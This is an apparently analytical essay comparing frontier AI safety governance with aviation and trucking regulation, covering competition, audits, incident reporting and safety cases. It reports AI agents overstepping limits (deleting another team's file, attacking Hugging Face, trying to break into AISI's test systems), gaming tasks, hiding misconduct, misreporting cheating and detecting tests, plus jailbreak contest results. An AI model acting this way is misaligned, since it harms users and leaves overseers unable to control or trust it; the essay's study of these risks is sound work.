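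Murdick and Vogel (2025), in *AI needs the equivalent of the ‘black box’ in aviation*, warn that companies that skimp on safety risk a lower market value, lawsuits and years of lost trust. They say airlines learned that their business depends on safety. The airline studies give this only modest support, since a fatal accident cut an airline's share price by an average of 1.3 percent the next day.

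Market pressure should work better on everyday failures. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A business that lost files this way would have good reason to switch to another developer's model.

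The incentive fails for catastrophes, because a company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. Suppose that skipping some tests saves a developer $500 million and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so skipping the tests is a net loss for society. But if the company is worth $300 billion, its owners' expected loss is only $300 million, so they gain on average. An airline near bankruptcy faces the same temptation, but in AI even a very rich company can face it, because the possible damage is so large.

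Insurance could correct some of this, as Congress hoped when it made trucking companies carry it. AI developers have no comparable federal requirement, and insurers are asking governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that governments should decide these requests quickly, one way or the other, and buy AI only from frontier companies with explicit cover for AI risks. An insurer that knows it is covering AI accidents has a reason to ask how safe the developer is. But no insurer could pay for a trillion-dollar accident, so insurance would mainly push companies to prevent smaller ones.

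### Rivals and release dates

Lower profits were associated with slightly more accidents at airlines, and the association was clearer at trucking companies. The carriers in these studies all had to meet the same federal safety standards, so competition could reduce only what a carrier did beyond the minimum. Frontier AI developers face a much lower legal minimum, and most of their safety work is voluntary.

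Competition can weaken a voluntary safety commitment, as Anthropic's safety policy shows. The original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. An executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

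Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry measures, but Anthropic promises to follow some of them if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic has also newly committed to public reports on the risks of its models and outside reviews of those reports.

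Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. This could happen. Similarly, if one airline had doubled its training budget and lost its passengers to cheaper rivals, the average passenger might have ended up on a less safe flight. But any company can use this argument at any time to justify continuing, and outsiders have little way to check it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word.

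OpenAI's conduct is harder to interpret. Its pause in August shows that a developer can slow down alone, though OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026, a summary of a company post). Yet by September 11 it had launched Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026), so the report is weak evidence either way.

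A simple condition describes the choice that each developer faces. It will hold back for safety if:

benefit to the company of a safer model > loss from falling behind rivals

A rule that binds every developer makes holding back less of a competitive disadvantage, because rivals have to hold back too. Airlines could all afford to train pilots because such rules kept any of them from winning customers by skipping the training. In 1997 the airlines, their unions and the government went further by forming the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, whose members agreed not to compete on safety. UND's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025), by an air safety researcher, proposes a similar body for AI.

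OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, makes a related proposal that developers agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. It does not specify where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass the check. An agreement among rivals to slow down might also raise antitrust questions, as agreements on trucking rates would have if Congress had not exempted them.

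The airlines' agreement is a less encouraging precedent for AI than it looks, because the FAA already required every airline to meet a high standard. Without such a standard, the first AI developer to leave a similar agreement would gain the most. Competitive pressure on safety carries over to AI and is likely to do more harm there than it did in transport.

### Do newcomers learn?

New trucking companies had more accidents than established ones, and their record probably improved with experience. That improvement depended on frequent feedback and on bad companies going out of business.

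Some AI developers are clearly doing better than others. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by fooling the scoring system or crossing a boundary they should respect, instead of doing the job. The test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. The table combines figures from Gray Swan and InternetUA.

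| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Small differences near the top of the table mean little, because 0.8 percent of a few hundred runs is only a handful of cases. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too wide to be due to chance.

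Experience does not explain the ranking. Google DeepMind is one of the oldest AI laboratories, and its models' cheating rates range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. Gray Swan's reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon are dated six days apart, yet Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a similar spread and attributes it largely to how developers train each model. If so, a newcomer that trains its models carefully could do better from the start than an established company that doesn't.

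Open-weight models, which anyone can download, raise a separate problem. Those from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's test, though two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worse still. In November Gray Swan ran a contest in which participants tried to get models to break their safety rules. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, failing in 0.3 percent of attempts, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, failing in 11.4 percent. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 70 percent chance of breaking the Nvidia model, and someone who tried 100 times would have about a 25 percent chance of breaking the OpenAI model.

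The learning curve carries over only partly to frontier AI, and least of all to open-weight models. A developer that learns of a weakness in a closed model can fix it for every user at once, but it cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. When a trucking company fails, its trucks come off the road, but downloaded models can stay in use after their developer fails.

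### Inspectors with less power

Transport companies competed on price while inspectors with legal powers oversaw them. This oversight was weaker than it looked in the early 1980s, when the FAA neglected its inspections, but the agency could always ground an aircraft or an airline.

The European Union comes closest to this in AI. The European Commission's AI Office can now evaluate general-purpose models, and the Commission can restrict their sale and fine their makers. Unlike the FAA, the Commission does not have to approve a model before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has neither kind of power over frontier models, since federal reviews are voluntary. According to Hiscott and colleagues, the White House also decided not to publish its framework for testing frontier models, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the reviews are.

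The center's $15 million a year would pay for about 83 people at the $180,000 the FAA expected each extra employee to cost, and probably fewer, because AI engineers are expensive. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about half that many people for a single company, plus help from Boeing's own designees, and still misunderstood the software behind the 737 MAX crashes.

Several writers want AI to have something closer to the FAA. Mukunda (2025), in *How to Regulate AI?*, suggests in his title that governments regulate AI like airlines. *Certified Safe* (2024) works out the details, using the way the FAA approves aircraft designs as its model:

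1. A developer that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power applies for permission before it starts, describing the model and its security measures.
2. During training, the regulator and the developer agree on what the model must satisfy and which experiments will show it.
3. The developer runs the experiments, the regulator checks the results, and a certificate sets out the conditions for release and for safety work afterwards.

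The best part of this approach is that it starts before training. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a check on the finished product would have come too late. An aircraft, by contrast, endangers nobody while it is still a design on a computer.

The second step is the hardest. The FAA can specify what a safe wing must withstand because engineers have studied broken wings for a century. Two of the five main challenges in *Certified Safe* are the lack of comparable requirements for AI and the lack of reliable experiments to test them. The other three are companies using models internally without permission, a computing threshold that may catch the wrong models, and the burden on American innovation. The paper also cites the record of US airlines as proof of the FAA's success, but that record leaves out the people killed in the two 737 MAX crashes, which involved foreign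 airlines.

AI testers face a danger that aircraft inspectors do not, because the model they are testing may try to break into their systems. AISI once gave a model a cybersecurity task that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have worked if its systems had been less secure. An agency that tests frontier models therefore needs strong computer security as well as staff and legal powers, and a budget of $15 million has to cover all of it.

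### Independent auditors

Private auditors could fill part of this gap faster than governments. Brundage and colleagues propose that outside experts with access to confidential information check AI companies' safety and security claims. These auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before it is released or after it is stolen.

The proposal ranks audits by four levels of assurance. At the first level, roughly the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. The second requires more inside access, and Brundage and colleagues think the leading companies should reach it soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

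METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) shows that some of this is practical. In February and March 2026, METR, which tests AI models, ran a pilot assessment of the risks from agents that developers use inside their own companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave it access. But they took part voluntarily, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

The main weakness of private auditing is that the company usually pays the auditor. Boeing paid its designees too, and many of them felt pressure from the company. An outside auditor is more independent than an employee but may still want the contract renewed. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to jobs in the industry, and that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also recommend a body to supervise the auditors,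 modelled on the US body that oversees auditors of company accounts.

Clark and Hadfield would go further and let private regulators compete for business. A government would set the outcomes AI companies must achieve, license the regulators and require every AI company to hire one. Competition should reward regulators that find cheaper ways to reach the government's goals, but it could equally reward those that overlook violations. Clark and Hadfield treat credit rating agencies as a warning, since the agencies did badly before the 2008 financial crisis under a similar mix of public and private oversight. The government would therefore have to tell good regulators from lax ones, which takes much of the expertise that governments lack.

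The truck audits seem to have worked, despite ICLE's doubts about auditing, but the inspectors who did them could fine a company or shut it down. A private auditor can only report problems, so its influence depends on whether a regulator, an insurer or a large customer acts on the report.

AI audits also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its model, and they want automatic monitoring between full audits. AISI worries that fast releases will leave outside testers too little time to check their results. Annual visits are useful in trucking because a company's maintenance habits change slowly, but an AI developer may release several models in a year.

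### Learning from accidents

Flying became safer partly because investigators found out why aircraft crashed and regulators acted on the findings. This required accidents to leave evidence, happen often enough to show patterns, and do little enough damage that the industry could continue and improve.

AI's smaller accidents could meet these conditions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent knowingly exceeded its permissions and took steps to hide it. The list is useful for studying causes, but it can't be used to calculate an accident rate because nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out or how many cases went unnoticed. If the number of listed cases doubled, that could reflect a higher rate of misbehaviour, more use or better reporting.

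Near misses in aviation posed the same problem until radar recorded them automatically. Murdick and Vogel want a "black box" for AI that records what happened when a system fails. They would require reports of high-risk incidents and let people report other incidents confidentially, without punishment. The UND article also proposes a button in every AI product so that users could send unsafe answers to a shared safety body as well as to the developer.

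Reports from users would miss many of the worst cases, because users cannot report actions that an agent hides from them. Asking the agent does not solve the problem. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Models also frequently cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

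Complete logs of what AI agents do are the closest equivalent to radar. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour. But the FAA had data on thousands of close encounters between aircraft near Washington and did not act on it. AI logs also belong to the companies, and AI has no established counterpart to the NTSB, which can investigate an accident without depending on the company involved. Outsiders learned much of what they know about the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI.

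Some possible accidents are too large to learn from at all. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, give an example of a safety goal for an AI system. The chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people should be no more than 1 in 10 million per year. Experience could never show that a system meets this goal. If nothing happens for n years, the data rule out a yearly risk above about 3 ÷ n at the usual level of confidence:

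3 ÷ 0.0000001 = 30 million years

Airlines avoid this problem because they make about ten million flights a year, and each is nearly a separate test of the system. Copies of an AI model are not separate tests, because they share the same flaws and can communicate with each other, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

Developers would therefore have to argue in advance that a system is safe. In nuclear power and aviation, companies do this with a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence and reviewed by someone else. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says safety cases should ideally exist before a developer continues certain kinds of frontier training, but that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation.

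Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. Critics say safety cases can create false confidence. Frontier AI also lacks the decades of crash investigations that support safety cases for aircraft. Its safety cases have to rest on tests and on small incidents like those METR collects, and nobody knows how many small incidents it takes to produce a large one.

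### Are newer models safer?

Much of the improvement in transport safety came from technology. The newest airliners crash less often than older ones, and they would have been safer under almost any rules. If AI became safer in the same way, regulators could safely wait.

There is some hope that more capable models misbehave less often. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. AISI tested mostly earlier models on cybersecurity tasks and found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time.

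A low rate is only part of the risk, as a simple equation shows:

total harm = number of tasks × share with cheating × average harm per case

Suppose a new model cheats a tenth as often as the old one. If customers give it five times as many tasks, and each instance of cheating does three times as much harm because the model has more access and skill, total harm still rises by half. AISI warns that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and more damaging when they work.

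OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards. A newer AI model can be more dangerous in the wrong hands because it is more capable, unlike an aircraft that simply has better engines. It can also be more useful for defense, since it can find flaws for the people who need to repair them.

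AI tests can also mislead in a way that aircraft tests do not, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. According to Anthropic's policy, models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

ICLE makes the strongest case for expecting technology to lower risk, but that case concerns specific products more than frontier models. It argues that old rules keep safer products off the market. Under the usual rules for medical devices, a company may need new approval each time its tumour-detection software learns from more cases, which could freeze the software at an earlier, less accurate stage. ICLE also cites a Johns Hopkins system that detected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, nearly six hours earlier than older methods and cut deaths by 20 percent. In 2018 General Motors asked for an exemption from car standards written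 for human drivers. The safety agency took 15 months to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew the request in 2020, before the agency had made a decision.

These delays can cause deaths, much as high air fares once did by keeping people on the roads. ICLE suggests judging a product by its results instead of prescribing its design, which is a good remedy where regulators can measure the results. The Food and Drug Administration has already moved in that direction by letting companies get approval in advance for planned changes to medical software.

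The argument depends on knowing what the new product replaces. A regulator can compare deaths with a sepsis detector to deaths when doctors work without it, or deaths with self-driving cars to deaths with human drivers. There is no older, more dangerous product to compare with a model that can break into well-protected computer systems, so nobody can calculate how many deaths a delay would cause. ICLE's examples are a good reason to rewrite the rules for medical devices and cars, but repealing the frontier AI laws would not get those products to patients or drivers sooner.
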